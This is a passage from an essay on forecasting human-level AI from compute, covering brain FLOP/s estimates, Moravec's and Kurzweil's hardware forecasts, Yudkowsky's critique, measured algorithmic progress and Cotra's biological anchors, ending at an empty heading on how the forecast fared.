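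The genome has limited room for such a head start. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to set the strengths of 10^14 synapses individually. The genome could still specify how brain areas connect, what infants pay attention to and how synapses change. A child can learn whichever language the family speaks, so the vocabulary and most of the grammar must come from experience. If the head start is mainly a good design for a learner, developers might be able to copy it without repeating evolution, but first they would have to find out what that design is.

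Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, has argued that the brain is very large for the amount of data it gets. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size and its data. According to the best-known one, from the Chinchilla project, a fixed amount of training compute gives the best result at about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses is a parameter, the brain would need 2×10^15 tokens to match that ratio, about five million times what a well-read twenty-year-old has heard and read.

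An undertrained learner, one that is large for the amount of data it sees, wastes compute but can need less data, because a larger model usually learns more from each token. That tradeoff could suit an animal, since a longer childhood gives it more chances to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly requires more food. For AI developers, by contrast, text has been almost free and chips expensive, so they had little reason to build models that learn from less text.

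In 2025, Kim and colleagues directly tested how much model size improves data efficiency. Extrapolating to an infinitely large single model, they found a data efficiency of only 2.29. Their largest real model had seven parameters for every token of text, whereas the brain has 250,000 synapses for every word a well-read adult has met, so the extrapolation could be badly wrong at that scale. Still, with known methods, size alone seems to explain very little of a thousandfold gap. The brain may not even be undertrained for its size, since by age 20 the signals from one eye come to about 3×10^15 values, more than the recommended number of tokens.

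That leaves the possibility that the brain has a better learning algorithm. Mandal and colleagues made a large gain on the same text by changing the training method, so ordinary training leaves much of the information unused. One difference the BabyLM organisers mention is that a brain might learn again from its memories of what it has heard. It would then be rereading its data too, and a count of words heard would not include the repetition.

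*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, raises the possibility that people learn with less total compute as well as less data, which is harder to explain than using less data alone. A very large brain could explain why people need less data, but it would use more compute for each word. If people use less of both, they must have a better algorithm, a head start or richer data. The comparison above supports the idea that they use less of both if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, but not if it runs at 10^17.

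These explanations overlap, and probably more than one is true. For example, a genome that encodes a good learning algorithm gives the brain both a head start and a better algorithm. If the brain's advantage comes mainly from its algorithm, one discovery could sharply reduce the compute needed for training. If it comes mainly from the brain's size, developers could train on less text, but they would need larger models and more compute.

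### One training run for millions of copies

Comparing one model with one child may also be biased against the model, because a developer can copy a trained model, while each person has to learn to speak from the beginning. If a million copies share the 4.2×10^24 FLOP from the earlier example, each copy's share is 4.2×10^18 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 70 minutes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman discusses AI systems as a population of researchers that grows with the supply of compute.

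A large model also learns far more than a child does. It can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, a wider range than any one person could cover. Its 10 trillion tokens are about as much language as 25,000 well-read people take in by the age of 20, so it might be fairer to compare the model with everything that group knows between them. Frank adds that researchers often give models difficult reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help, which makes it hard to tell how large the gap in ability is.

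However, breadth can't explain the whole gap. Models entered in BabyLM don't need to learn law or dozens of languages, yet after training on 100 million words they still understand less than people do. Nobody knows how to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and have it understand one language as well as the child does, even if it knows little else.

It is fair to spread the training compute over all the copies when estimating what AI labour will cost, but not when forecasting the date of the first human-level system, because a developer has to pay for the whole training run before there is anything to copy. The prospect of running millions of copies still affects that date indirectly, because it makes a much larger training run worth paying for.

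## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts: whether hardware or algorithms held AI back

Between 1988 and 2005, Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts that date human-level AI from the brain's computing speed and the price of hardware, without accounting for training. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, chose a price at which people would buy a machine that fast, and extended the trend in computer prices to find the year when such a machine would reach that price.

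Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power kept rising. He recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers were using computers that did 10^6, so they found the figure horribly pessimistic. He hoped that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years.

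In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* equates this to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In the book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, if prices kept falling as they had. He forecast "human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) instead gives the forecast for human-level AI as about 2010, which was Moravec's date for the supercomputer.

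By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 operations per second, and he expected home computers to match it before 2030. He based the forecast on a $1,000 computer because he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when humans were already plentiful. Such machines would have to be that cheap to sell widely, but a government or a company might pay far more for the first one.

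In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2×10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 device to match one brain in 2019 and a thousand brains in 2029. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the function of every region of the brain, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020.

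| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 | done by 2004 for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 | done in 2017 by a $700 graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | before 2030 | nearly done in 2022 for about $1,600 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | about 2,000 times short |
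| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | around 2020 | about 1,000 times short |

The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, and the cards are Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 4090. Kurzweil's shortfalls are calculated from the V100's price of about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s. These comparisons all treat one instruction as one FLOP, which is crude, but Moravec's hardware forecasts were clearly good and Kurzweil's were too optimistic by about ten doublings.

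Neither man thought that fast hardware would become intelligent by itself. Kurzweil told Forbes that the controversy was now about algorithms, and he expected these to come from studying the brain with increasingly precise scanners. According to AI Impacts, he predicted in his 2005 book that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029, about nine years after the necessary hardware arrived. Moravec foresaw the split between training and use. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, such a supercomputer would perform 3×10^24 FLOP in a year, close to the 4.2×10^24 needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. However, Moravec based his forecast date on the robot's computer rather than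 the factory's.

### What AI could do when the hardware arrived

According to Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5×10^12 operations per second. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005, and its Roadrunner passed 10^15 in 2008. Single graphics processors reached these speeds later, with the V100 at 10^14 in 2017 and the H100 at roughly 10^15 in 2022, both using the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks.

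| Year | Hardware | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Supercomputer at 10^14 | Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 2008 | Supercomputer at 10^15 | Programs filtered spam well but could not reliably tell cats from dogs |
| 2017 | One GPU at 10^14 | Programs beat the best Go players and labelled photographs well, but could not write a coherent page |
| 2022 | One GPU at 10^15 | ChatGPT wrote fluent prose and short programs, with many errors |

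Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that it was becoming feasible for computers to tell a dog from a cat. They took more than ten years to do it, and in that time supercomputers passed both of Moravec's figures for the brain.

If Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, some computers have had enough raw speed to match a person since 2008. Eighteen years later, AI systems still can't do everything a person can. So the estimate, even if correct, was not enough to predict when AI would match people. Researchers might have lacked the right algorithms, or the compute to discover or train them.

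### Moravec's case that hardware set the pace

This argument is older than the forecasts. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that a good enough program could reach that level on the computers of 1976.

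Moravec complained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that this attitude had left AI researchers with weaker machines than they needed. Twenty years later he supported the complaint with a history of the computing power used in AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so as prices dropped, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and by 1998 robots were driving cross-country and programs were transcribing speech.

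Moravec's best example is software for reading printed text, where faster computers changed which kind of program worked best. At the end of the 1980s, on computers running at 10 million instructions per second, the good programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 million instructions per second, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later programs learned everything that way.

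In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI groups to the other 1% would gain only about seven years of hardware progress, and that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, progress would speed up even after that cut.

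Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, something else would hold them back. But in the conditions of 1998, he thought, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". A few days later he offered a simple model in which human-level AI needs 10^14 instructions per second, a standard research computer does 10^8 in the first year, and the same money buys twice as much computing power each year.

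| Researchers | Computing power each, compared with standard | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | 14 |

Moravec didn't believe the ten researchers could make every necessary discovery in 14 years. He said discovery takes trial and error and a good deal of luck, and that luck depends on making enough attempts.

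That answer undermines much of the hardware view. If discoveries can come late, the hardware date is only the earliest possible date, and the actual date depends on how fast people make discoveries. Hanson said the model needed a formula for the rate of successful experiments, given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines, but nobody in the exchange could supply one. He added that if adding researchers never became less effective, the sensible plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

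Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked examples, such as chess and speech, that researchers already considered limited by computing speed. Many had therefore avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said most of what people know is unconscious, and that reproducing it would require both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. The later success of systems trained on huge amounts of text fits his answer better than it fits the views of the researchers he criticised.

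### How cheap compute helps people find algorithms

The hardware view becomes stronger if compute also speeds up the search for better programs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that compute is the more likely cause of most AI progress, because the compute applied to AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few. More compute helps directly, because the same program performs better with it. It also helps indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments and take an interest in algorithms that would have been useless on a slower machine.

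Chess shows how slow hardware can hold AI back indirectly. Computers can be fast enough to run an algorithm long before they are fast enough to help people find it. By Hippke's first estimate, modern software could have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994. But Stockfish's developers found their improvements by testing each change over thousands of games on much faster computers, and a programmer in 1994 would have had to guess which changes helped.

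The comparison between labour and compute is weaker than it looks. Researchers in 2020 could build on everything published before them, so a count of researchers understates what they knew. Labour and compute also rose together over sixty years, so their effects are hard to separate even if they grew at different rates.

### Yudkowsky's case that knowledge was missing

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in answer to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned, but he begins with Moravec because he thinks they made the same mistake. The date of human-level AI, he argues, depends on three things:

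- how much computing power is available, which rises steadily and is easy to plot;
- how much people know about building minds, which rises too, but which nobody can measure;
- how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

The compute needed for human-level AI falls as knowledge grows, while the compute available rises. Human-level AI becomes possible when the two lines meet. Moravec could draw only the line for available compute. The other line should show the compute needed with the methods known at each date, but he used his estimate of the brain's compute, which stays constant as human knowledge grows. Yudkowsky thinks this is no better than having no second line.

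He compares the brain's operations with its power supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. They presumably use computation in very different ways too, and people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about those differences.

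The analogy between watts and FLOP/s goes too far. Researchers have repeatedly seen that more FLOP/s let a chip run a better program, which more watts do not. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Moravec also replies, reasonably, that human engineers are not so incompetent as to need a thousand times the brain's compute, and that hardware progress would make up even a thousandfold error in only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have matched a spider's vision and agility.

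His better argument comes from the history of machine learning. In 2007, the winning entry in a contest to predict people's film ratings averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. A modern developer would train one large model instead, but at the time nobody had a standard way to get better results by adding compute, so faster computers were of limited use. Making a neural network wider helped little, and making it much deeper stopped it from learning.

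AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5×10^17 FLOP to train. Blue Gene/L, running at full speed, could have done that in an hour and a half in 2005 if anybody had known the design and had a million labelled photographs. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Roadrunner more than three years. So computer vision lacked a method and training data, while a language model like GPT-3 also needed faster hardware.

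Byrnes goes further in arguing that algorithms are what held AI back. If he is right that one gaming PC could run human-level AI, the hardware is already in millions of homes and only a learning algorithm is missing. On his figures, training need not be an obstacle either. A system that ran at 10^14 FLOP/s and learned as it went, as people do, would perform about 6×10^22 FLOP in 20 years, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The claim is hard to test because only finding the algorithm would directly confirm it.

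### Measurements of algorithmic progress

Researchers can measure part of what Yudkowsky said nobody could plot. They choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and find how much compute successive programs need to reach it.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train image classifiers. According to Alexander (2026), *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they retrained models released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it was as accurate as AlexNet. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubles in power every two years would improve only about 11-fold over the same seven years, so better algorithms contributed more than better chips for this task.

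Algorithms in older fields have improved at similar rates. With hardware held fixed, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, making the software nearly 700,000 times faster. A 2013 survey of six areas of computing found halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Alexander reports estimates for recent frontier models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each FLOP three times as effective each year, for a combined growth of nearly 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 46% of this growth and compute 54%, which gives little support to either side of the dispute. The share that supports Moravec's argument is less than 54%, because his argument was about falling prices,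 and much of the growth in compute came from companies spending more money and running their chips for longer.

These figures also don't cover the breakthroughs that the two sides disagree about, because nobody can measure a saving in compute until some program reaches the chosen level. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Cotra's assumption that the compute needed halves every two to three years. He said that, on this assumption, people using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. Epoch's faster rate would raise that to about 60,000 times, but the objection still holds, because the neural networks of 2006 were too shallow to make good use of even that much.

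### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that a three-fold yearly saving is not a property of the algorithms alone. They started from an earlier estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main improvements of those years on small models and found that these reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. Other improvements, taken from published studies, added less than another factor of ten, which left more than 99% of the estimated saving unexplained.

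Most of the missing saving came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs, the leading language models until about 2017, are networks that read a text one word after another. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes all the words of a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a series of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Extrapolating this advantage to the largest models raised the total compute saving they could explain to a factor of 6,930.

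When a method saves more compute in larger training runs, its share of the credit for progress depends on the order in which we count the changes. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 2 in a training run of 10^17 FLOP, and the saving doubles with each tenfold increase in the size of the run, reaching a factor of 128 at 10^23 FLOP. Developers adopt the method and also move from the small run to the large one. If we count the growth in compute first, the method gets credit for a factor of 128, but if we count the method first, it gets credit for a factor of 2 and the rest is attributed to compute. Both calculations are correct, and further measurement can't settle which one to use.

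This also changes the history Yudkowsky tells. A researcher with a small computer might try a design like the transformer, see almost no benefit and drop it. Large computers let people both see that the design was better and use it. The breakthroughs McCarthy thought AI needed may therefore have depended on the hardware Moravec forecast.

The result is mixed evidence on Byrnes's claim. If algorithms improved small training runs less than a hundredfold in eleven years, the field was not moving quickly towards human-level AI on a gaming PC. But AI companies own very large computers and look for methods that work on them, so they might easily overlook, or never look for, an algorithm that helps most on small machines.

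### The change of method that Yudkowsky expected

In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained by the usual methods, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He supposed it would perform about as well as GPT-4, which did not yet exist, "but not much better". He was certain that better methods than deep learning were possible, but much less sure when people would find them. He thought deep learning would still be the leading method when human-level AI arrived only if that happened early, before 2030 or perhaps 2040.

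Alexander thinks no such change of method had come by 2026. Developers still train large neural networks, the formulas that relate performance to compute have mostly held, and improvements in technique still look like multipliers on compute. He finds one change in the trend since 2020. In about 2024, developers began to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute at run time, and the length of the tasks that models could finish began to rise faster. Alexander doesn't think this is the sort of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. His reading favours the hardware view, since developers kept adding compute to roughly the same design and kept getting better systems.

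The other reading is that nobody ran the experiment Yudkowsky described. The systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In 2021 Yudkowsky named this last technique, called mixture of experts, as the kind of small shift that could upset a forecast, although he didn't expect it to succeed. Long reasoning is also a new use of compute, and he had said that the first human-level AI would use compute in a way that forecasters weren't imagining. On this reading, the plain GPT design might well have stalled if developers hadn't kept finding new ways to use their chips.

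Alexander's reading fits better. Yudkowsky counted an improved mixture of experts as part of deep learning, and if every useful refinement counts as a change of method, his prediction could hardly have failed. Under the second reading, though, his prediction is not flatly refuted, and that reading is right that adding compute worked only because people kept improving the methods.

He also argued that human-level AI would probably come well before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would have decades to find something better. Alexander judges that this was basically right and that deep learning did succeed quickly. The direction looks right, but it is too early to say which possibility will come true, because no AI can yet do everything a person can.

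Byrnes could still be right even if deep learning produces the first human-level system. That system's compute would be enough for the task, as Deep Blue's was for chess in 1997, but someone might later find an algorithm that does the same work on a gaming PC.

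## Cotra's biological anchors: from brain FLOP/s to training compute

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive from the price of running a machine as fast as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict this from the price of training instead. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's summary, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

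Cotra's starting point is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which is an estimate of running compute. Her main method turns it into a training total in five steps:

1. Take 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
2. Multiply by ten, in case the neural networks of 2020 are less efficient than brains. This gives F, the compute the model uses per subjective second, as 10^16 FLOP. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model reading text, that means three or four words, however fast the chips run.
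3. Estimate P, the number of parameters in a network that uses this much compute.
4. Estimate how many data points a network with P parameters needs. Cotra's formula for this is K × P^α, where K and α are constants fitted to the training of smaller networks.
5. Multiply by H, the length of one data point in subjective seconds. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length.

Put together, the formula is:

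training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

For the third step, Cotra notes that a typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to match human speech, reading and reactions. The model would do between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so at 10^16 FLOP per second it would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3×10^14, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

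In one of her examples K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. With those values, 3×10^14 parameters need about 6.5×10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each data point lasts 8.8 hours (32,000 seconds), which is the median of the range Cotra considers most likely, the result is:

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^35 FLOP

Cotra uses a range of values for each input, and her median for this case is 3×10^34 FLOP, about a seventh of the example's figure. The model in the example would go through 650 billion years of experience, or 20 billion lifetimes of 32 years. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, put the price of this sort of training in 2021 at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

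### Horizon length

Horizon length is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A language model learning grammar gets that feedback after every token, while a model learning to run a company might get it only after years. Cotra says horizon length is her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

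Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, needed 400,000 subjective years of play. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning. To find out which of two models learns better, a developer has to let both of them learn something, which takes time. In animal evolution, the equivalent test took a whole generation, which lasted months or years.

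Cotra gives the modest example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take 2×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, training the same model would have cost under $60,000.

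There are also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise a child for doing homework whose benefits arrive years later. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Finally, a long task may depend mostly on skills that play out over short periods. A game of DOTA takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

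Most tasks mix skills of different lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Later evidence favours the shorter end, though it is indirect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This "time horizon" is how long the task would take a person, not how long a model waits for feedback during training. Language models get most of their training one token at a time, with some later practice on longer problems. If they can finish tasks that take a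 person hours, then much of what they learned over short horizons must carry over to long ones.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander instead takes the same trend to rule out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems could already do most tasks of that length and were not yet AGI. That shows that being able to do seconds-long tasks is not enough for AGI, but not that training has to use longer ones.

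### The six anchors

Cotra used six "anchors", each a different guess about which biological quantity the training compute should resemble, and gave each a probability of being right.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one childhood, with a penalty for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
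| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with hours to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles all the computation in animal brains since neurons first appeared | 10^41 | 10% |

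The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. All these figures are for the methods known in 2020.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's running compute but cuts the parameters from 3×10^14 to 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Each parameter would then have to take part in millions of operations per second, whereas in ordinary networks it takes part in between one and a hundred per input. Cotra was sceptical that anyone could soon design such a network, and noted that a mouse has about as much DNA as a person. On this anchor, the model that learns video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had built one.

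Cotra's evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds, ago. She takes the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and supposes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would do 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. (Alexander's review gives 10^45 for this anchor, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.) All living humans together do only about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, which is less than her estimate for the worms.

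Cotra treats this figure as close to an upper bound. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP in training, which by her estimate animal brains collectively perform in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

### The lifetime anchor and the factor of 1,000

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six, and it depends most directly on the brain's computing speed. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from birth to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, which gives 10^27. Her median in the table is 10^28 because she also gave less probability to totals that companies could easily have paid for by 2020. At 2020 prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million, and she thought that if that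 were enough, somebody would already have done it.

She calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, but she has several reasons for a large number:

- Models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes.
- A model that needs ten times the brain's running compute would also have about ten times the parameters, and so would need more data. A tenfold inefficiency in running therefore becomes nearly a hundredfold inefficiency in training.
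- Christiano had compared human technologies with their counterparts in nature. The human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought training was more like making something than running it.
- Babies may get a head start from evolution that a model would have to make up.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes rejects the factor, arguing that it counts inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a machine would need, so it includes any loss in moving from a brain to a computer.

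Byrnes uses electricity as an analogy. At 5×10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would be a mistake to raise that estimate to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than biological ones, because the 200 kilowatts already describes a human artefact. Byrnes thinks Cotra makes the same mistake with FLOP. He would put the factor well below one, by the same reasoning as in his pocket-calculator analogy.

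The objection works well against the comparison with nature, but it doesn't answer the point about data. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of the compute needed to run something brain-like for one second, and it doesn't include how many seconds of experience that system needs. A method that needs 100 lifetimes of reading would still need them on more efficient chips.

Byrnes answers that an algorithm like the brain's would learn from as little data as the brain does. That is probably right, but nobody has such an algorithm. He says openly that he assumes one exists, that it differs fundamentally from deep learning, and that people will eventually work it out. Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a model with methods that a few years' work from 2020 could produce, so she had to allow for methods that learn slowly. Byrnes's figure applies later, after the brain-like algorithm is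 discovered, so both estimates could be right.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, more than Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That equals about 500 human lifetimes if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, or about five if it runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

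Companies could have done larger training runs. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies avoided larger runs partly because a very large one would occupy their chips for months. They had also found that extra training in reasoning gave similar gains for a tiny fraction of the compute.

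Some models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP can write fluently, program, and do some jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. But no such model can do everything an adult can, or learn a language from a childhood's worth of words. The world's economic growth also hasn't jumped from about 3% a year to about 30%, as Cotra said the lifetime anchor would imply.

So deep learning does not turn compute into ability as efficiently as a child does. Cotra's version of the anchor, with its factor of 1,000, is harder to judge. Grok 4's training used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is below the anchor's target of 10^28, but that target was for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have made each FLOP three times as effective every year, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than ten times the target. This is evidence against the anchor but doesn't refute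 it, because Cotra's range had a long upper tail.

Byrnes's version remains untested, because training runs with other algorithms have no bearing on it.

### Years of learning per year of work

Training and running compute are much closer together for a person than for a machine. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes observes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's figure that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running the system for a year.

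In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky supposes that the first transformative system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. These figures are on the low side of Cotra's estimates and would suit a system developed around 2036. Training would then take as much compute as running the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could therefore use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

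Cotra's formula helps explain the difference. Training compute includes the model's running compute, F, as a factor, so dividing training compute by running compute leaves H × K × P^α, the amount of experience the model goes through in training. A person's ratio is 20 because a person has 20 years of experience, while Karnofsky's model would have 300 million years. The brain's speed affects this ratio only through the estimate of how many parameters the model has.

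The 70-billion-parameter model in Min's example falls in between. It takes 4.2×10^24 FLOP to train, and about 4×10^11 FLOP/s to run if it reads three tokens a second, as a person might. The compute used to train it could run it for about 300,000 years at that speed. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, expects a much larger number for more capable systems. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the hardware used to train such a model could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That would be like a workforce of tens or hundreds of millions of people, about the size Karnofsky describes.

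Byrnes says he has no great explanation for why the two ratios differ so much, other than that different algorithms are different. He sees some truth in Shulman's suggestion that the brain is undertrained for its size, but doubts that this explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills tend to level off with practice.

The ratio affects what happens once the first human-level system exists. At a ratio of 20, a developer who has just finished training can use the same amount of compute to run 20 copies for a year. At Karnofsky's ratio, the developer can run a workforce the size of a large country's. If Byrnes is right both about the ratio and about a gaming PC being enough to run AGI, people could also train one on widely available hardware. He doubts this would change much for regulators, because he expects trained models to leak eventually anyway, and adapting one takes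 far less compute than training it.

### How the forecast fared

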